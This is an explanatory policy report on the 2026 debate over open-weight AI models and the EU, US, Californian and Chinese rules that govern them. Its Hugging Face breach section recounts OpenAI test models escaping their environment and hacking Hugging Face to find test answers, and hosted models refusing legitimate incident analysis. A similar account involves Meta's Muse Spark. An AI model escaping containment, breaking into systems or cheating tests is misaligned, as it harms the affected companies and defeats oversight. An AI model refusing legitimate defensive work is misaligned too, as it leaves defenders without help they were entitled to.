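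On 27 July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter defending open models. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning them, and he called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend). He welcomed proposals to exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and action against large-scale distillation. He doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails its tests.

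In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls a ban on all open models "a terrible idea" but wants the government to ban individual models that fail a safety review. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objects that the Trump administration's voluntary review programme apparently leaves out open models. His main example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from the same tests on that account.

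### What defenders of open models ask for

In 2023 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gathered signatures for its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The statement admits that malicious people can abuse open models, but says that this is equally true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It calls the belief that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, urged the White House and Congress to use great caution in deciding "whether and how to regulate" the publication of open models, which leaves room for some rules (Mozilla, 2024).

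The 2026 letter came after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the best American ones, and after reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. When it was published on 24 July, 25 companies had signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir (Lichtenberg, 2026). PPC Land soon counted 77 signatories. Although Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, both signed over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign.

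*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter hosted by Microsoft, asks US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories also want more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They are close to Amodei on distillation, favouring targeted legal action against unlawful copying. They neither endorse nor reject mandatory tests, but prefer protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". This suggests that they would act mainly after harm had occurred, whereas Amodei wants to look for danger before release.

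Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* to leave weights easier to obtain and instead put the controls into the chips that run them.

### Why permanence matters

MIRI's case for a strict condition on release can be set out in four steps:

1. Nobody can take back weights once they are public.
2. People keep finding ways to get more out of published models, so a model that seemed harmless may later become dangerous.
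3. Tests before release can't reliably rule this out.
4. Therefore, developers should publish weights only if they are confident that the release won't cause significant harm.

The signatories of the 2026 letter accept that developers can't control weights once they are released, but they don't think this justifies a prohibition. The best argument for their position is that permanence isn't harmful in itself, since a published bread recipe is permanent too. On this view, the decision to release a model should depend on how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and also on the benefits people would miss if the developer waited.

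Delaying an open release for testing can be worthwhile even when publishing the model immediately would do more good than harm on average. Suppose that an open model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, but has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous and causing harm worth 1,000. Publishing it now is worth 100 − 50 = 50 on average. If the developer first spends a year on tests that are certain to reveal any danger, it has a 95 percent chance of publishing a safe model with nine years of benefits left, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 on average.

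If the tests reveal nothing, the developer faces the same gamble a year later with less to gain, and waiting is worth only 90 − 50 = 40. The permanence of a release is therefore a reason to delay only if the developer can learn something by waiting. This is a difficulty for MIRI, which has little faith in current tests. A developer that learns nothing by waiting must either accept the risk or withhold the model indefinitely.

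### Who controls capable models

Defenders of open models also argue that restricting open weights would give a few companies more power over a technology on which much of society may come to depend. If only those companies can run the most capable models, they decide who may use them, for what purposes and at what price. Open weights let others use and adapt such models without permission. The letter's signatories add that businesses could become tied to one supplier, and that a failure at one company could affect everyone who relied on it.

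In June 2026, after hearing of a jailbreak, US officials used export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). This supports the case for open release, because a business that has built its product on a closed model can lose access in this way, whereas one with its own copy of an open model can keep using it. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the block on Fable 5 made the signatories' worry about restrictions reasonable. But the block also shows an advantage of closed models, because the government could act on a reported fault while only one company held the weights.

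The argument matters even more to countries that can't train their own models. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computers) in only 39 countries. Of the 101 regions with the processors that AI needs, 49 were in China or the United States. An organisation elsewhere can download a small open model, adapt it to a local language and keep its data at home.

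However, having the weights doesn't give a country the means to train the next model, so it still depends on a foreign developer to keep publishing. Gomes accepts that running a model cheaply isn't the same as being able to build one. People with more processors also get more out of the same weights.

Amodei also worries about power, but mainly in the hands of authoritarian governments. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Open release elsewhere would do little to prevent this. But his point doesn't address the complaint about a few American companies, including his own.

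A better reply is that most of the benefits don't require the most dangerous models. The signatories themselves recommend keeping the largest models for the hardest problems and using smaller, specialised ones everywhere else. If tests were mandatory only for models that are close to being dangerous, most factories, hospitals and schools could keep using open models. Testing could still favour large developers, because a thorough worst-case test takes a bigger share of a small company's budget.

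### Scrutiny by outsiders

One argument for open release is that outsiders can find faults that a developer's own staff miss or have reasons to ignore. They can find some of these faults only if they have the weights, so more open release should lead to safer models. Mozilla's signatories say that experience with other technologies supports this, and the signatories of the 2026 letter compare open release with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet.

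Outside access has helped safety research. Researchers found child abuse images in LAION-5B because the dataset was public, and any laboratory with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and check Anthropic's results. MIRI agrees that letting many researchers study models is important for making them safer.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker for repairs. A corrected version of a program protects the people who install it, but a corrected model doesn't protect anyone from people who keep the old one. Attackers may even learn what to look for from outsiders' discoveries. Amodei therefore disputes the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, though he gives no measurements for either possibility.

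Researchers don't always need public weights. MIRI proposed that the US government fund limited access to the internals of powerful models through the National AI Research Resource, a programme that provides computing power to researchers. This might preserve much of the research benefit while keeping the number of copies small. But someone has to choose the researchers. If the developer chooses, it may leave out its sharpest critics, and people with unusual ideas or no university post are likely to find it harder to get access.

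### Help for defenders

The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect attacks and practise against them. Open models give these tools to many teams, including those that a closed developer would turn away. They conclude that restricting open models would weaken defence.

This argument also assumes that giving everyone the same model helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei rejects this as a general rule. In biology, he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He mentions Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated the development of Covid-19 vaccines. A laboratory with the same model as the attacker would still have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people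 to take it.

The balance is less clear in cybersecurity, where fixes are much faster. Defenders can search their own programs for flaws before an attacker does, but an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated, so the outcome depends heavily on how fast ordinary organisations install fixes.

### The Hugging Face breach

An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave defenders of open models their best example. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July. AI agents broke into the company's servers and obtained internal data and credentials. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to pick out suspicious activity, detected the intrusion.

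The security team then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first sent this material to leading closed models through their commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Forlini later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

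The team turned to GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. None of the stolen credentials or other sensitive data in the log had to leave the company.

The case is strong evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate defence. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that anyone in the middle of an attack needs tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code. He said open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission".

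The attackers in the Hugging Face break-in were closed models, so the break-in doesn't show that open release helps defenders more than attackers. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym with their refusals reduced and its usual filters switched off. They used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. This is good evidence for another of the signatories' claims, that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe.

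Hugging Face might also have managed without GLM-5.2 if it had already belonged to a vetted-access programme, which gives approved defenders fewer restrictions. OpenAI added it to one after the breach. However, defenders have to apply in advance and trust the provider with their data. Hugging Face didn't know at the time whose models had attacked it, so if it had sent its logs to OpenAI, it would have unknowingly given the evidence to the company responsible.

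GLM-5.2 was also far from the best model for attacks. It never took full control of a program in Anthropic's later benchmark, while GLM-5.3 sometimes did. A model can evidently be very useful for reading logs without being able to build the most difficult exploits, so this case is a weaker argument for publishing models that can build them. But CAISI found that even GLM-5.2 would help anyone develop simpler exploits, and attackers could download it as easily as Hugging Face did.

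Smaller organisations would struggle to copy this response. Like GLM-5.3, the model is too large for ordinary computers. Hugging Face had the servers and specialists to run it at short notice. A hospital under attack would probably have neither, though a security company could run the model for it.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, concluded from the case that there is "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hugging Face itself advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack, but added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

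### Whether restraint is pointless

Many people doubt that restraint by one developer or country achieves anything. They reason as follows:

1. If one developer holds back a capable model, another will soon publish a similar one.
2. Anyone in the world can copy public weights within minutes, whatever the law in one country.
3. Therefore, holding back hurts the careful developer and its customers without making the public safer.

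There is good evidence for the first step. *Beyond the Binary* points out that Anthropic treated its closed model Opus 4 as potentially dangerous in 2025, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks. These benchmarks don't measure Anthropic's specific concerns, but the case suggests that one company's caution may achieve little. In March 2024, MIRI thought open models might match the closed models of the day in about two years, by early 2026, but the gap for leading open models soon shrank to a few months.

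MIRI nevertheless wants regulation, because it thinks powerful models are most likely to spread if nobody regulates them. This exposes a weakness in the argument that restraint is futile. If every developer publishes because it believes someone else will anyway, they make that belief true. A rule that applied to all of them could change the outcome, even though restraint by any one of them would not. "Futile" also seems too strong when a delay of several months gives software makers time to fix many flaws.

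MacCarthy replies that a ban can do a lot of good even if some people evade it. Most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all these companies. A banned model would still circulate secretly, but ordinary businesses would avoid it. He compares this with laws against guns and child abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

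Guns are a poor comparison for model weights because copying a file costs almost nothing. Child abuse images are a closer match because they are files too. Laws and moderation have made them much harder to come across on ordinary websites, yet offenders still trade them on the dark web. A ban on a dangerous model would probably work similarly. It would stop casual users and law-abiding companies, but not a determined group, which would need only one copy. It would work better for very large models than for small ones that run on a home computer, because most attackers would have to rent the processors to run a large model.

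Gomes thinks restriction could make matters worse. He argues that without a supervised alternative, people would turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and foreign providers that Western regulators can't inspect. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors despite export controls, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that employees used prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade bans on things they can already get, but they are weaker evidence about unpublished weights, which people can't get unless someone steals or leaks a copy.

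Gomes proposes instead to build controls into AI chips. The chips would keep a secure record of large training runs, report regularly to an authority, and tie the most capable models to approved installations so that nobody could copy them freely. This last control seems hard to reconcile with open release, which means letting people make copies. The removal of safeguards would also go unrecorded because, as Gomes himself stresses, it takes very little computing power. Older chips would remain outside the system for years.

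All of these proposals are hardest to apply to developers in other countries. Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to be effective and would need China's agreement. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they would endanger China too. MacCarthy suggests that the United States allow only models that pass its tests into its market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part. This could influence companies that want American customers, but not a developer that gives its model away and doesn't need them.

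### Commercial interests

Both sides include companies that stand to gain from the position they take. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports accusations that the company wants to protect this business from competition. Sacks made a similar accusation on X against the leading closed laboratories. Tighter limits on chip exports, which Amodei also supports, would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

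Among the signatories, Nvidia sells processors, and The State of AI points out that it would sell considerably more of them if thousands of companies ran their own models than if everyone used a few hosted services. Microsoft earns money from hosting both open and closed models. Hugging Face has built its whole business on open models, and Nvidia is buying it.

OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well, since restrictions on foreign open models might have helped them. But signing required little of either company and did not commit them to publishing their best models. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) asked whether the support was genuine.

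These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims, especially when they choose their own examples, but they don't prove an argument wrong. Whether a public model helps defenders more than attackers depends on how people use it, not on who profits from selling chips or subscriptions. MIRI, which sells no models, shares some of Anthropic's concerns, and Mozilla defended openness long before the trade dispute over Kimi K3.

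Several participants in the debate have conceded points against their own interest. Hugging Face declined to use its breach as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Amodei called harmless open models a public good and agreed that they strengthen competition. The signatories wrote that modified versions of open models are hard to trace or reverse. These concessions leave a much narrower dispute than the public quarrel suggests, mainly over the small number of models that might be dangerous.

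### Disagreements about facts and about values

Part of that dispute concerns facts that researchers could investigate:

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Can tests before release find a dangerous ability? | Comparisons of test results with what people later get out of the same weights |
| Do attackers or defenders gain more from a public model? | Separate studies for each field, including how quickly organisations install repairs |
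| Does removing a model from the main sites stop many people from misusing it? | Records of the models that police find on seized computers |
| Can vetted access replace public weights for research? | Comparisons of the faults that researchers find with each kind of access |
| How large are the benefits of open models? | Direct measurements of their use and economic value |

The benefits of open release are as poorly measured as the harms. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of the economic effects of open models, so it relied on related research, such as an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2 percent to national economies.

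With better evidence, Amodei and many of the signatories would probably disagree less. He wants to use tests to determine whether open models add risk, and they also call for rigorous evaluation, so both sides would find it hard to ignore a clear result for a particular model.

MIRI and the signatories also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. MIRI holds that developers have no right to impose extreme risks on people who haven't consented to them, so the developer must show that a release is safe. The signatories want protections that respond to demonstrated harm, so whoever wants a restriction must show that it is needed. If a new model's test results were unclear, the developer would have to keep it private under MIRI's approach but could publish it under the signatories'.

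People also disagree about how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against modest but widespread benefits. Two people might agree that a model has a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a disaster and still disagree about releasing it. One may think no ordinary benefit justifies risking so many lives, while the other may give more weight to the clinics and small businesses that would have to do without the model. Further tests could change the estimate, but they couldn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

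The two sides may also have different people in mind. The letter's signatories write about American leadership and prosperity, Gomes about countries that can't train their own models, and MIRI about all of humanity. A rule that protects American companies could make poorer countries more dependent on them. Releasing a model could help a ministry in Brazil but also expose people elsewhere to an attack. The developer decides whether to release the model and is accountable to these groups only through the law.

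## What laws and governments require

As of December 2026, a developer in the European Union or the United States can publish a model's weights without a government licence. China reviews many AI services before companies offer them to its public, but its main rules on those services don't deal with weights. The table answers four questions about each set of rules, using California to represent the American states.

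| | Must the developer test before release? | Must it protect the weights? | Who answers for a modified copy? | What can authorities do after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, if the model poses systemic risk | Yes, for the same models | The person who modified it, but only after a very large change | Fine the developer and order it to withdraw the model |
| United States (federal) | No, the review is voluntary | No general duty | No special rule | Prosecute people who misuse it |
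| California | Large developers must publish their risk assessments | Large developers must say how they protect unreleased weights | No special rule for small changes | Fine developers that break the law |
| China | Yes, for many public services | No specific rule | Whoever offers it as a service | Suspend the service |

### The European exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers must keep technical documents for the authorities, provide information about their models to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

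Developers of open-source models don't have to meet the first two duties. To qualify, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the licence must let people use, change and pass on the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's design and use. The Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced, explain that the documents are meant to help businesses understand a model before they build on it. With an open model, those businesses can examine much of this themselves.

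The Commission interprets "open source" strictly. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it collects personal data for any reason other than security from people who want access. Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 might not qualify either, because it requires very large companies to pass a security review before offering the model as a service.

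Under the European Commission's *Recital 104*, the exemption for openly licensed models does not apply if a model poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

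The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations). A common way to estimate this number is to multiply six by the number of weights active for each token and the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. GLM-5.3 has about 40 billion active weights, and a model with that many would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

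A model can therefore be good at hacking and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk anyway, but it first has to learn what the model can do. With an open model, it may learn this only after the weights are public.

The EU AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The European Commission's 2025 code of practice gives more detailed rules, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must report on their tests and safety measures by the time a model goes on the market. They must also protect the model's weights until the weights are published or deleted, unless a more capable model is already available for download. This security requirement is meant to prevent leaks and theft, and developers remain free to publish. Meta refused to sign the code, so it must show compliance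 in other ways.

### European rules on modified copies

The EU AI Act treats someone who modifies a model as its developer only if the change is very large. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. Often nobody outside the company knows how much that was. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models* explains that the threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

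Few current modifications are expected to reach this computing threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This spares a hospital that trains an open model on its own terminology from the duties of a large AI company, which it couldn't reasonably take on. But the threshold also leaves out people who remove safeguards, because the amount of computing is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so ten minutes on one uses at most about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The threshold for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵, roughly twenty million times as many.

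Anyone who modifies a model enough to cross the threshold has to document only the modification. But if the original model poses systemic risk, they take on all the duties for such models, including notifying the European Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Other European laws can apply to smaller changes. A company that builds an open model into a high-risk system, such as software for selecting job applicants, must follow the rules for those systems. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the Act's exception for open-source systems "surprisingly limited". A new directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. Under it, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer and may have to compensate people it injures. But the directive excludes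 free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably protect a hobbyist who uploads a modified model.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

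A withdrawal order wouldn't remove copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The threat of a fine is more useful because it gives the developer a reason to test the model before releasing it.

### American policy from the NTIA report to Executive Order 14409

In July 2024, the NTIA advised the US government not to restrict the weights of the models then available. It recommended collecting and evaluating evidence on the risks, and being ready to act if they grew. At the time, an executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

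That month, the outgoing Biden administration had also issued a rule on exporting AI chips and model weights. It banned exporting the weights of the largest closed models to countries such as China. In most other countries, only companies from the United States and some close allies could store those weights, in data centres that met strict security standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule exempted published weights because, in the Commerce Department's view, quoted by Gomes, the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence currently outweighed the risks. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule.

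The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan favoured open models more strongly than the NTIA had. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models, and directed agencies to encourage open models and help researchers and small companies get the computing power to use them. It also called for CAISI to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber skills. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in its section on the review authorises a mandatory licence for developing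 or publishing models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an older power to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the legal basis as a 2018 law on technologies essential to national security and a rule that lets the department require a licence for particular exports. The June order did not remove these powers, and the department later eased the restrictions.

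In principle, the department could send a similar letter to an American company about to publish dangerous weights, but it would have to act before publication. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that open models have so far escaped export licensing because nobody can contain them once they are public. A developer might challenge the letter as a restriction on free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and advises lawmakers to build speech protections into any licensing system.

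### Why the federal review misses open models

The federal review apparently leaves out open models, although their developers most need to learn of a problem before release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that open models from US companies were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

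Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and MacCarthy considers it voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls. If they are right, the government puts real pressure on developers of closed models and hardly any on those who publish their weights.

In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary. It includes safety checks by internal and external auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House later gave developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors. Meta and Nvidia publish weights, so these auditors could examine their models before release. But the accord doesn't bind the Chinese companies that publish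 most of the leading open models.

### The American debate on Chinese open models

In 2026, US officials considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese open models. They were concerned more about dependence on China and alleged copying of American models than about missing safeguards. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, an article by ChinaTechNews.com (2026), relayed an Axios report that the administration was considering limits on government purchases and warnings about cybersecurity. In 2025, the Commerce Department also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing the laboratories' technology without a licence.

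*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the department had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over alleged copying. That month, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, mentions the order and quotes a Chinese industry expert who considers such measures political.

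In November, the administration next discussed a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story carried by Hindustan Times, says it was unclear whether the plan had much support. It adds that officials had so far not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies.

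Two House committees also published a report on the subject in November. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds it vague about security risks but praises its advice to build up American open models. In August, by one count it cites, 60 percent of American requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open models, most of them Chinese. A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones had already advanced in September (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

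These measures could reduce the number of businesses that use Chinese models, but they would do little against misuse, because criminals don't sell software to the government or list their suppliers on a website. An American open model would need the same tests and protections as a Chinese one.

### Bills before Congress

Several bills would replace voluntary reviews with mandatory ones. A Senate draft from September would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Newer proposals leave stronger state laws in place. The table combines details from Hashim and colleagues, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

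| Bill | Main proposal | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA review before release, lasting 30 days with a possible 30 more | In committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside AI companies, and power to block a release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Approval for each advanced model, with tests by independent organisations | Just introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Under revision |
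| AI Kill Switch Act | A duty to keep the ability to shut a system down, and emergency shutdown orders | In committee |
| China FIREWALL Act | No Chinese open models on government devices | In committee |

A government's power to block an open-weight model is useful only if it can be used before the weights are published. The American AI Security Act would require developers to hand over a model before its first release and generally follow the NSA's recommendations, but they could release it if the NSA missed its deadline.

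Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act would be the strongest of these bills, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. By then, open models will probably have caught up with today's best closed models. The bill would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, is poorly suited to open models. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A developer that gives its weights away may earn far less than $500 million from the model, and it couldn't shut down other people's copies. The Act might cover a large cloud company that sells access to the model.

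None of these bills is law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Trump can veto a bill, and AP reports that he has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

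### California and New York

California's legislature tried to deal with copies outside a developer's control in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. Critics objected early on that no developer of an open model could do this, so legislators limited the duty to models and modified copies that the developer still controlled.

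SB 1047 would still have given developers some responsibility for copies of their models held by others. Before making a model available, they would have had to take reasonable care that neither it nor modified versions of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would have become responsible for the result. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people would use them.

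A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over two and a half times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, and imposes most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as a release, so open models are not exempt.

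SB 53 mentions weights in two places. The framework it requires from a company must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, a duty that ends when the company publishes them. Developers must also report the theft of a model's weights to the state, but only if the theft results in death or injury. A quiet theft like those RAND's experts worry about could therefore go unreported under this rule. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation in court, but it can't block or recall a model.

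New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to report the theft or accidental release of weights, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the final version doesn't include the ban on risky releases. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

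### China's rules for public services

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. They exclude research and development that doesn't lead to such a service. Zhipu therefore has to follow them for its Chinese chatbot, but the rules don't clearly apply when it posts weights on an American website for users abroad.

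A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company tests its model on a sample from a list of questions it should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the sample. The standard mainly covers illegal and politically sensitive content.

In China, a company that offers a service using a model is responsible for what the model produces, even if it is a modified copy of one that someone else built. The company must stop illegal output, retrain the model if necessary and report the problem. The standard also directs companies that build on another developer's model to use one already registered with the authorities, which gives open-weight developers a reason to register if they want Chinese customers.

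Chinese authorities can inspect a service, order changes and suspend it. They can also have rule-breaking foreign services blocked. These powers give them strong control over what the Chinese public can easily use, but don't extend to a person in another country who runs a Chinese model privately. The risk framework that Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI deals with harmful fine-tuning, but it is voluntary.

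### One model released, modified and misused in three countries

Suppose a company in Beijing trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights on Hugging Face. A programmer in France removes the model's refusals in ten minutes and uploads the modified copy. Someone in California downloads it and uses it to break into a hospital's computers and steal patient records.

In China, the company needed a security assessment if it also offered the model to the public as a chatbot. That assessment wouldn't have covered what a foreigner could do with modified weights.

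The company has to follow the EU's AI Act because it made the model available in the EU too. The model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so the open-source exemption doesn't apply. The company should have notified the Commission, tested the model and reduced the risks, and it needs a representative in the EU. The Commission can fine it if it did none of this, though the fine may be hard to collect if the company has no business in Europe. If the company met all these requirements, it may owe nothing, even though the model helped a criminal.

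The French programmer used far too little computing power to become responsible under the AI Act. EU countries also punish people who supply programs designed or adapted mainly for breaking into computers, if the supplier intends others to use the programs that way. A prosecutor would struggle to prove this about a general-purpose model whose uploader says he dislikes censorship.

The person in California has committed a crime whichever model they used. Executive Order 14409 directs federal prosecutors to prioritize such cases when they involve AI, but the police still have to find the attacker. The Beijing company has no duties under SB 53, because its model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The hospital could sue the company or the programmer for negligence, but it would have to prove that the modified model made a difference to the attack, and then enforce the judgment abroad.

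If the company had been American and had announced the release in advance, the Commerce Department could have tried to make it get a licence before publishing the weights. If the weights had leaked from the Beijing company before it put the model on the market, the European Commission might have found it harder to show that the AI Act applied.
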